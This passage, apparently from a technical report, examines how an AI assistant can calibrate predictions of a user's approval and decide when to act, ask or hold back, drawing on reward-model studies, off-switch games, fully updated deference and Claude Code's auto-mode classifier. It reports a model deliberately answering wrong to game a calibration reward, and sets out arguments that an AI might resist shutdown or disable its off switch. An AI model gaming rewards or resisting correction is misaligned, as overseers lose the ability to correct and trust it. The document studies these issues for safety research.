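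| Method | Gemma-2-9B: agreement | ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B: agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, no training | 77.7% | 11.8% | 67.2% | 18.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 8.3% | 74.0% | 15.3% |
| Ten labels per prompt | 83.1% | 9.7% | 82.6% | 13.4% |
| One label, Brier reward | 87.1% | 8.8% | 85.8% | 10.2% |
| One label, log reward | 85.5% | 11.4% | 82.4% | 14.7% |

The Brier reward gave the best agreement on both models, so using many prompts with one label each worked better than using a few prompts with ten each. The training did less well on calibration alone. On Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than any trained version, although Li and colleagues write that their methods beat it on every measure.

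The researchers simulated the "population" in this experiment by prompting Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, with randomly chosen personas. Real people may disagree more, or about different things. On a separate dataset, the trained Gemma model's answers matched the human labels 73% of the time.

Even a perfect match to a real population wouldn't calibrate the model to one person. The population figure is an average over users:

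population probability = average over users of P(this user approves)

In the subscription example, a predictor that returns 60% for everybody is perfectly calibrated across all users, but its predictions always come true for some users and never for the others. The failure is more serious when nearly everyone agrees. If 98% of users accept a supplier's standard terms and the manager objects to them on principle, the predictor will be 98% confident and wrong about her every time. Pooled tests won't reveal this, because a calibrated 98% prediction should be wrong 2% of the time, and the users who object make up that 2%. To find the error, the builder has to compare the predictions with the manager's own answers. Li and colleagues wanted judges that represent a whole population fairly, so they weren't trying to solve this problem.

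### Language models as judges for one person

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether language models could predict a person's choice from their profile. The models chose between two responses and rated their certainty from 1 to 100. GPT-4, the best model overall, averaged 72.5% accuracy across four datasets, including 94.6% on a dataset where one response plainly reflected something in the profile. On OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers, its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

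Dong and colleagues then set a certainty threshold of 80. The table compares answers on either side of it for OpinionQA and PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses.

| Model and dataset | Right when certain | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 108 of 120 (90%) | 612 of 871 (70%) |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 385 of 480 (80%) | 1,526 of 2,535 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | 964 of 1,366 (71%) | 928 of 1,640 (57%) |
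| GPT-3.5, OpinionQA | 1,641 of 2,890 (57%) | 58 of 102 (57%) |

GPT-4's certainty separated easier predictions from harder ones, but it was high for only 12% of the PRISM cases and 16% of the OpinionQA cases. GPT-3.5 was certain about almost everything and no more accurate when it was certain. The same certainty threshold therefore means different things for different models. GPT-4's ratings also needed checking, because its certain answers on OpinionQA were right 80% of the time, which would be good calibration only if it had rated nearly all of them close to 80.

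The profiles were probably part of the problem. Dong and colleagues point out that a model can infer little about what someone likes to drink from knowing that the person is a doctor. They gave 300 of the OpinionQA cases to human judges, three for each case, who saw the same kind of profile. The judges' majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

All these models are now old, but Ahn and colleagues' 2026 survey comparison also suggests that a profile isn't enough, and Wu and colleagues' permission predictor improved once it had people's actual decisions. The manager's assistant also has a record of her decisions, so its builder can check the model's stated certainty against her answers, as in the table of 100 purchases.

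### Calibration of recent reward models

Two reward models from 2026 have low calibration errors, though neither predicts what one user would approve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes OPRM, which gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. A wide spread of probabilities means the model is unsure, and two peaks can represent annotators who disagree. Before training, the underlying model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%. Training on human and AI preferences between responses reduced this to 10.6%, and adding labels that marked responses as good, normal or bad reduced it to 5.2%.

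The researchers measured this on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after merging the nine ratings into the same three levels. So the 5.2% describes how well the model's probabilities fit broad levels of quality. It may also make the model look better calibrated than it is, because some RewardBench data has leaked into models' training data, which is why the same paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its accuracy averages.

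Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.8% for WildReward, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model. They measured confidence by the difference between two responses' scores and converted this into a probability with a formula fitted on half of a benchmark called RM-Bench. They then measured the ECE on the other half. This is a fair test for new cases from the same source, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities would be right elsewhere. Larger score differences did indicate higher accuracy, which rose to 87% when the researchers kept only the half of the comparisons with the largest differences.

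The figures for OPRM and WildReward aren't comparable with each other because they come from different tests, both of general judgements of quality.

### Where overconfidence comes from

Too little data is the simplest cause. If the manager has approved all four toner orders so far, the probability that best fits her record is 100%. But someone who approves only 84% of toner orders would also approve four in a row about half the time. Adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal gives a more cautious estimate of 5/6, or 83%. Logistic regression has the same weakness. If one feature perfectly separates her few approvals from her refusals, the fit keeps improving as the weight on that feature grows, and the predictions approach 0% and 100%. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

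Training that rewards only correct answers can also cause overconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained three small language models to answer questions and state their confidence. They compared reward schemes that gave one amount for a right answer and another for a wrong one. When a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, the stated confidence didn't affect the reward, so training did not encourage accurate confidence. Of the schemes compared for calibration, this one produced the most overconfident models.

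Rewarding only calibration failed in a different way. When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. Qwen 2.5, the smallest Qwen model in the study, learned to do this. Its accuracy on the easy questions in a mathematics dataset fell to 0.03%, compared with 95% when the reward depended only on correctness. The log score had the same effect.

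Combining the two rewards works if they are in the right proportion. Consider a scheme that pays 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p and reports p honestly can expect:

expected reward = p − k × p(1 − p)

When k is 1, this equals p², so a better chance of being right always raises the expected reward. When k is 2, it is negative whenever p is below one half, and the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues observed this on a reading task. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, setting k to 2 lowered accuracy on easy questions from 62.7% to 53.0% and more than halved it on hard ones, from 21.0% to 9.6%. With k at 1, accuracy was 63.2% on easy questions and 20.3% on hard ones.

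An assistant that learned both to propose purchases and to predict the manager's answers could exploit a bad reward in the same way, by proposing things she is sure to refuse.

Tan and colleagues also designed schemes that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which would suit a predictor whose false approvals are harmful. Models trained this way were generally less overconfident. But the scheme that penalised overconfidence most heavily reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy on easy questions in another mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%. All these results come from questions with definite right answers, so they may not apply to predicting what somebody wants.

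Training towards agreement with the user might also inflate confidence. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training on people's preferences can make a well-calibrated language model less well calibrated. Sahoo tried to isolate the effect of agreement by rewarding Qwen3-8B, an open model, for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident language. One comparison model had no extra training, and another had ordinary training on correct answers to trivia questions.

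Calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. On the 1,000 exam questions, the ECE was 9.7% without extra training, 9.9% after trivia training and 10.3% after training for agreement. A gap as large as the one between the first and last figures would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The training may have been too weak, since the original model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. The exam questions also don't seem to have included a user's opinion, so the test couldn't show whether the model had become overconfident when agreeing with someone. The result leaves open whether training for agreement harms calibration.

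### Rescaling the predictions

If a predictor ranks purchases well but its probabilities are too extreme, the builder can rescale them. Platt scaling converts a score into a probability using two numbers, a and b, fitted on cases that weren't used to train the predictor:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

Peng and colleagues used this method for WildReward. Temperature scaling is simpler. It divides the log-odds of each prediction by a single number, T:

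new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

A T above 1 moves every prediction towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves every prediction away from 50%. In the table of 100 purchases, a T of 1.4 lowers the 98% predictions to 94%, which matches the manager's answers. But it also lowers the 90% predictions to 83%, although she approved 90% of those purchases, and the 70% predictions to 65%, although she approved 75% of those. The log score improves only from 0.377 to 0.370. Chance could explain the differences between the predictions and her approval rates in the table, so that gain might disappear on new purchases.

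Neither method changes the order of the predictions, as long as a is positive. If the predictor ranks an unwanted purchase above a wanted one, it will still do so after rescaling, and if it predicts 97% for every purchase, the rescaled predictions will also all be equal.

Methods with more numbers to fit can correct more kinds of error but need more data. Sahoo used matrix scaling on exam questions with four options each. This method has 20 numbers to fit and can also change which answer ranks first. He fitted it on 200 questions, and on the other 800, the ECE of the model trained for agreement fell from 10.7% to 4.2%. Sahoo suggests that agreement training left an error that rescaling couldn't remove, because the trivia-trained model ended lower, at 3.7%. But the model without extra training ended higher than both, at 6.0%, which makes that explanation doubtful.

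Some corrections don't need labelled answers. Li and colleagues tested one that measures a model's bias by giving the model an empty input, such as "N/A", and subtracts that bias. It made Gemma's calibration worse, raising its ECE from 12.9% to 16.0%. For the manager's predictor, a correction based on a few dozen real answers is probably safer.

### Ensembles and approximate Bayesian inference

A builder can also train several models, called an ensemble, on the same record and average their predictions. If the models disagree about a new purchase, the average moves towards the middle. Bayesian inference applies the same idea more systematically, weighting every possible model by how well it explains the record. A neural network has too many possible settings to consider them all, so researchers use approximations.

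Zhou and Biyik reduced the computation needed by tracking the uncertainty in only 200 combinations of a network's settings and updating it after every answer. Their method learned preferences from 60 comparisons and trained roughly five times as fast as an ensemble. In a calibration test, it had the lowest ECE of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind an ensemble that also chose its own questions. But the test used only one simulated walking task, three repetitions and artificial answers. The method also assumes one person with one set of preferences. On labels pooled from several people, neither it nor its competitors predicted the answers well.

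An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of language models that vote on which of two answers is better. Such models often have similar training data, so they can agree for the same wrong reason. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, the majority of a 17-model panel was wrong 34% of the time.

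Ba and colleagues then built a risk score from the panel's uncertainty, how well each model's answer fitted the others', and how much the answers changed when the researchers reordered the options or changed the instructions. In the half of the comparisons with the lowest risk, the panel was still wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22% to 25% for the other methods they tested. The risk score worked much better on multiple-choice exam questions, where it reduced errors from 23% to 6%. Some of the Chatbot Arena errors may reflect people with unusual tastes, which a panel can't detect from the answers alone. If all the models in the manager's ensemble learn that she approves cheap orders, they will all confidently predict that she'll approve a cheap order from a supplier she dislikes.

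### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a set of plausible answers, which can be "approve", "refuse" or both. The assistant acts alone only if "approve" is the only answer in the set. The method works with any predictor and guarantees that the set contains the manager's actual answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%.

For each past purchase that wasn't used to train the predictor, the builder calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the predictor gave to her actual answer. The builder then sorts the scores and picks a cut-off. With n purchases and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in this position, counting from the smallest and rounding up:

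position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

With the 100 purchases above and α at 0.1, this is position 91, where the surprise score is 0.70. The set for a new purchase includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. When the predicted chance of approval is 90% or 98%, only "approve" qualifies, so the assistant acts. When it is 40% or 70%, both answers qualify, so the assistant asks the user.

The guarantee covers all purchases together, so for a user who approves 97% of actions, a set that always contains only "approve" would satisfy it. The builder can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for "refuse", using only past refusals. But the manager refused only 15 of the 100 purchases. To guarantee that the set includes "refuse" for 90% of the purchases she would refuse, the cut-off has to be the largest of those 15 scores, which is 0.98. "Refuse" then appears in every set, so the assistant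 has to ask about every purchase. If the builder accepts catching 75% of refusals, the cut-off falls to 0.90 and the assistant can act alone on the 50 purchases in the bottom row. With a 99% guarantee, the assistant could not act alone on any purchase until the builder had at least 99 past refusals.

All of this assumes that the past and new purchases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if the manager's habits change. It also fails if the builder uses only purchases the assistant asked about, because those are mostly the doubtful ones.

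### When new purchases differ from old ones

Suppose the manager approves 98% of supplies and 60% of software, but the predictor doesn't distinguish between them. If software is a tenth of her purchases, she approves about 94% overall, and a builder can rescale the predictions to match. If software grows to half of her purchases, her approval rate falls to 79%, but the rescaled predictor still returns 94%. The share of purchases it wrongly predicts she would approve rises from about 6% to 21%.

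Platt scaling, temperature scaling and conformal prediction all fail here because each relies on a correction or cut-off fitted to the old mix of purchases. Collecting more purchases from the old mix would make the correction more precise, but it would still be wrong for the new mix. If the builder knows which purchases were software, giving the old software cases more weight can restore the calibration. This works only if there are enough of those cases and her approval rate for software is still 60%.

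Ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods may do better on unfamiliar purchases, because models can disagree about these even when they agree on the old ones. But sometimes the models all extend the same pattern, and none of them may account for the manager's real reason for refusing. If she has changed her mind about software, no method can learn this from her old answers. The builder would first notice the change as a run of refusals among purchases the predictor had rated at 94%, provided the assistant was still asking her about some of them.

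## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

What the assistant should do depends on the chance that the manager would approve, how much harm an unwanted action would do, and how much a question would inconvenience the manager. A 94% chance of approval, even if correctly estimated, may be high enough for buying a box of pens but far too low for ending a supplier's contract.

### The threshold for acting without asking

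Let p be the probability that the manager wants an action, L the loss if the assistant takes it and she doesn't want it, and c the cost of interrupting her with a question. Suppose for now that she always answers correctly. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, the loss is c, whatever she says. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which means:

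p > 1 − c/L

The benefit of a wanted purchase doesn't affect the comparison, because she gets it either way. In the table, c is 1, so L is the number of interruptions that would be as bad as one mistake. The values of L are invented.

| Unwanted action | L | Act without asking above | Decisions without a mistake needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens she can send back | 5 | 80% | 15 |
| Toner she can't return | 50 | 98% | 150 |
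| A letter ending a supplier's contract | 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,000 |

If a builder sets one threshold for everything, the assistant will ask too often about pens and too rarely about contracts. The rule also needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. Earlier, the predictor gave 50 purchases a 98% chance of approval, and the manager approved 94% of them. If 94% is the true rate and L is 50, making each of those purchases without asking has an expected loss of 3, compared with a loss of 1 for asking.

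The last column comes from the rule of three, a standard statistical approximation. A predictor with error rate ε makes n decisions without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε. So after n decisions without a mistake, the builder can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Confirming an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without a mistake, or about 4,700 with one mistake.

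Those 3,000 decisions must all concern the same kind of action, and the manager has to judge every one, because her silence is weak evidence that she approves. Her whole record has only 200 decisions, and if she ends two supplier contracts a year, collecting 3,000 of those decisions would take 1,500 years. The predictor may well give a 99.9% probability that she wants to end a contract, but nobody can check that figure against her own answers. For rare and grave actions, the builder should write a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the predicted probability, such as always asking before ending a contract.

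### When the user doesn't read the question

Real users miss things. Let d be the share of unwanted actions that the manager refuses when the assistant asks. A question now costs c and still lets some unwanted actions through, so the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Acting without asking is better when:

p > 1 − c/(dL)

In Anthropic's controlled study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users catch mistakes at that rate (d = 0.136) rather than every time, and a mistake is 50 times as bad as an interruption (L = 50), the confidence needed to act without asking drops from 98% to 85%.

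Suppose a purchase has a 90% chance of approval. If the assistant buys it without asking, the expected loss is 5. Asking an attentive manager would reduce that to 1. If the manager is inattentive, asking adds a loss of 1 and leaves an expected loss of 4.32, for a total of 5.32, so the assistant does slightly better to go ahead. The purchase is just as risky, but the threshold for acting without asking is lower because an inattentive manager's answer gives her little protection. When L is 5, asking isn't worthwhile at any probability of approval.

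An assistant that estimates d from the manager's behaviour and adjusts its threshold would act without asking more often as she grew tired, even though its own questions had helped to tire her. If d fell from 17% to 5% over a long day, as it did over long sessions in Anthropic's study, the threshold for a loss of 50 would fall from 88% to 60%. A builder should try to fix a low d before treating it as a reason for the assistant to act.

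### Holding back

The assistant can also do nothing, which is worth zero. Suppose a wanted purchase brings the manager a benefit B, and p is the probability that she wants this one. If she stops every unwanted purchase when asked, asking is worth p × B − c on average, where c is the burden of being asked. Asking is therefore better than doing nothing when p is above c/B. If B is 10, c is 1 and the loss L from an unwanted purchase is 50, the assistant should do nothing when p is below 10%, ask when p is between 10% and 98%, and act when p is above 98%, because the expected loss from acting is then smaller than c.

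Inattention changes this much more than it changes the threshold for acting. With d at 0.136, asking is worth:

p × B − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L − c

Asking is now the best option only when p is between 83.1% and 85.3%. Below that range the assistant should hold back, and above it the assistant should act. The standing desk, at 55%, was clearly worth asking about before, but now the assistant should clearly do nothing.

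Holding back protects an inattentive user from unwanted purchases, but she also misses the ones she wanted. These formulas understate the value of asking, because the answer can improve later predictions as well as settle the present case.

### Questions that get a considered answer

A manager may stop more unwanted actions if her assistant asks her fewer questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant proposes 60 actions in a day and six are unwanted. If it asks about all 60 and her attention fades, so that her chance of stopping each unwanted action averages 10%, she stops 0.6 of them on average. If it asks only about the ten most doubtful, which include four of the six, and her chance is 17%, she stops 0.68 on average while answering a sixth as many questions.

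The assistant can also combine several actions into one question. Suppose it plans ten orders, each with a 99% chance of approval and a loss of 50 if unwanted. The expected loss is 0.5 per order, too little to justify an interruption, but 5 for all ten. One question about the whole list is therefore worthwhile if the user would catch more than a fifth of the unwanted orders. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, but users may also skim a long list.

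Sometimes the assistant knows that the user wants something done but not exactly what. Anthropic describes two such cases, adapted from its log of incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), and it tried to delete branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

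In cases like these, asking the user which option she wants is often better than asking for approval. Suppose the manager writes "order more chairs for the meeting room", and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she means folding chairs and a 40% chance that she means chairs to match the existing ones. If it asks "Shall I order folding chairs?" and she wants matching ones, it will need a second question, or she will get the wrong chairs if she says yes by reflex. "Folding or matching?" takes only one question and can't be answered with a reflexive yes, though she can still tap the first option without looking.

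To test whether an assistant asks at the right moments, a builder has to know what the user would have said when it didn't ask. The tests of Hedwig and the browser agent described earlier didn't measure this, so they don't show how many unwanted actions either system took without asking.

### The off-switch game

So far, this section has treated a question as a burden the assistant accepts to avoid a loss. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a related model in which the user's power to say no is valuable to the machine itself. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

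Let U be the value of the action to the human, who knows it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Being off is worth zero. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Without her, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). Deferring to her therefore gains:

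E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is above or below zero. In the purchasing example, U is B with probability p and −L otherwise, so the gain is the smaller of (1 − p) × L and p × B. Asking is worthwhile when the gain exceeds c, which gives the same thresholds as before.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 1, the robot estimates a 16% chance that the action is harmful, and deferring gains about 0.083. If the standard deviation is 0.25, it estimates a chance of about 3 in 100,000, and deferring gains about two millionths. If the robot holds the narrower belief when the wider one is right, even a tiny inconvenience will be enough to stop it from asking a question that is worth 0.083. A test of its average predictions wouldn't reveal the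 error, because its mean is correct.

The result depends on the human choosing according to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the robot only a fraction of E[U], which can't exceed what it would expect from the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike. An assistant that models the manager's refusals as random interruptions has no reason to ask her, because it can't learn from her answer.

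### Fallible humans

For a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisy-choice model, in which β measures how random her choices are. With a normal belief of mean μ and standard deviation σ, they showed that deferring gains:

σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that she allows an action of a given value, and a correction is any answer that overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if her corrections had nothing to do with U. The other term is large when the robot is very uncertain and she is clearly more likely to allow better actions than worse ones. The table applies the formula to a belief with a mean of 1.

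| Standard deviation of the belief | Perfect human | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

A negative number means the robot does better to act without asking. The same noisy human is worth consulting when the standard deviation is 2 but not when it is 1. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

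In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra doubt made it defer more but also made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The noisy-choice model doesn't fit people who approve dangerous commands without reading them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any pattern of mistakes and any belief about U. In this version, the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case.

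In the terms used for purchases, the advantage of asking over acting, before the cost of the question, is:

(1 − p) × d × L − p × f × B

The new quantity f is the share of wanted actions that the user mistakenly refuses. Suppose f is 2%, as assumed earlier for the likelihood ratios. With d at 0.136, B at 10, L at 50 and c at 1, these careless refusals of wanted purchases eliminate the narrow range of probabilities in which asking was still the best option. The assistant should now act above 83.3% and hold back below it.

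In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had a robot learn what a human wants from her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. They proved that deferring to a fallible human is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. If communication carries any penalty, such a robot won't defer even to a perfect human. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of her tastes, but it deferred in some cases under each of three methods that kept a range of plausible estimates.

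The simulation's result follows from the proof, but it also shows a practical problem with predictors that store one best guess about the manager's preferences and round it to "approve" or "refuse". They discard the uncertainty that the assistant needs to decide whether to ask.

### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the human and the assistant different information. In its example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

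| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it wrote, a rational user refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it instead runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version, the user can infer from being asked which code it has, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. So always asking isn't the best policy, even with a perfectly rational user.

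If the assistant tells her which code it wrote, she can allow exactly the two combinations that work, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always leave the decision to a rational human if it can pass on everything it has observed. A request to buy forty boxes of paper should therefore include the number already in the cupboard, if the assistant knows it. But in some of their games, passing on only part of the information makes the best assistant defer less often, and so does having a better-informed human.

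Other models also include the human's decision about whether to check the AI. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking while the human chooses between trusting it and checking. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always checks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the burden of the question from the burden of the check. The human bears the burden of the check only when her own information gives her a reason to intervene.

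Suppose a glance at a request costs the manager 0.2, a proper check costs 5, and an unwanted order costs 50. If she has to check every order the assistant asks about, it should act without asking when the probability that she would approve is above 89.6%. If she can tell at a glance which orders need a check, that threshold rises to 1 − 0.2/(50 − 5), or 99.6%. It is therefore worth showing her many more orders if the requests let her dismiss the ordinary ones quickly.

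### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to defer only while it still has something to learn from the human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objects that this reason eventually disappears, and he calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, leads CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response to CHAI from Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI.

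The argument starts with an AI that is unsure what humans value but believes their behaviour reveals it. If they try to switch it off, it should take this as evidence that it was pursuing the wrong thing. But rather than be switched off, it does better to keep observing them until it knows what they want and then pursue that itself. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it learns nothing new from their objections and gains nothing by deferring. An AI that foresees this may resist being switched off even before then, so that it can do the more useful work it expects to do later.

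With a normal distribution, the incentive to defer can fade quickly. Suppose the robot starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and each observation of the human has random error with the same standard deviation. After 15 observations, the robot's standard deviation is 0.25. If the mean is still 1, the gain from deferring has dropped from 0.083 to two millionths. If the robot's assumptions are correct, the gain is this small because the robot has learned almost everything it needed to know about this action.

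Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from how the human uses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the robot's access to information as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are informative.

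Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that has correctly learned what someone wants should sometimes overrule her, just as parents shouldn't obey every wish of an angry toddler. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when a person is not perfectly rational, an agent acting on her inferred preferences can serve her better than one that follows her instructions. On this view, the danger is that the AI has learned her preferences incorrectly.

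Critics can accept that and still think the objection succeeds. People want an off switch precisely for the case in which the AI has learned the wrong thing, and an AI whose model can't represent their true preferences may end up just as certain as one that got them right. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely such a faulty model is and whether its designers would notice in time.

An office assistant with a sensible model of the manager never finishes learning, because her budget, suppliers and tastes keep changing. Its builder can make its uncertainty about a kind of purchase grow with the time since she last answered a question about it. The assistant then keeps some reason to ask, though only about the kinds of change the builder thought to include.

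### Fixed rights of veto

Another approach is to make deference independent of what the agent believes. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: wait for the human's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Waiting scores +1 on the highest goal, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. Nayebi weights the goals so that no benefit from the task can outweigh this difference. The agent therefore waits whenever waiting is possible, however sure it is that the human would say yes.

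This removes the incentive that fully updated deference describes, but the protection depends on the user's judgment. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet these conditions and still do harm on average. His guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the human stops the agent whenever she should expect the action to be harmful, given what she knows. A user who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands falls far short of this. An agent that always waits also sends her every decision, which is likely to make her less attentive.

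The guarantee also assumes that the designer has specified the goals correctly. Nayebi extends it to an agent that learns the goals imperfectly, and the bound on the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors.

A builder can apply the same idea to only a short list of actions. The manager might reserve the right to approve new contracts, payments above $1,000 and letters to lawyers. The assistant would ask about these even when it was 99.9% sure she would approve. The rule also lets her make certain decisions herself, which she may want to do even when the assistant would have made the same ones. The cost formula leaves out this preference.

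### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode makes many of these decisions with general rules. It became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. It sorts actions partly by how much harm they could do. An agent can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those changes. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

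The classifier judges what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and when the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier examines the script. It interprets authorisation narrowly, so "can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't permit the agent to change anything.

The classifier bases its judgement on the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

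A fast filter runs before the more careful check. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the careful check cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to the 17% mentioned earlier. As with the threshold for asking, whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second check is worthwhile as long as letting a dangerous action through is less than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The miss rates come from a small sample, so the true ratio could be quite different.

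Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add prohibitions that hold even when one of their users asks for the action. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest standing permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier.

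When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it stops. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 1,000 checked actions would have about four wrong blocks, so 20 blocks would suggest that the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't or that the rules don't fit the task.

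Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the difference doesn't prove that auto mode prevented harm. But it fits the calculation above, in which questions to an inattentive user add little protection. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

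A builder could combine a general check like this, which doesn't learn one user's taste, with a predictor of the manager's approval. Fixed rules would come first and send any new contract to the manager. For everything else, the assistant would compare the predicted probability of approval with a threshold based on how bad a mistake would be. If buying an unwanted $90 pack of toner is as bad as 20 interruptions, the threshold with an attentive manager is 95%, so the assistant can buy the toner at 97%. It would still ask her about the $600 desk, which has a 55% predicted chance of approval.

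## When the model lacks the reason behind the user's decisions

Suppose the 170 purchases the office manager approved were all cheap and from domestic sellers, while the 30 she refused were all expensive and from foreign sellers. She refuses foreign sellers because returning goods to them takes weeks, and she doesn't mind paying more. But the predictor's only feature is price, so it can't represent her reason.

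If the predictor starts from a uniform prior, which treats every approval rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its estimates are:

P(approve a cheap purchase) = (170 + 1) / (170 + 2) = 99.4%

P(approve an expensive purchase) = (0 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 3.1%

When a foreign seller offers a cheap stapler, the predictor gives a 99.4% chance of approval, so the assistant buys it without asking, but the manager would have refused. The predictor also gives only a 3.1% chance to an expensive chair from a domestic seller. She would have said yes to the chair, but the assistant probably never proposes it.

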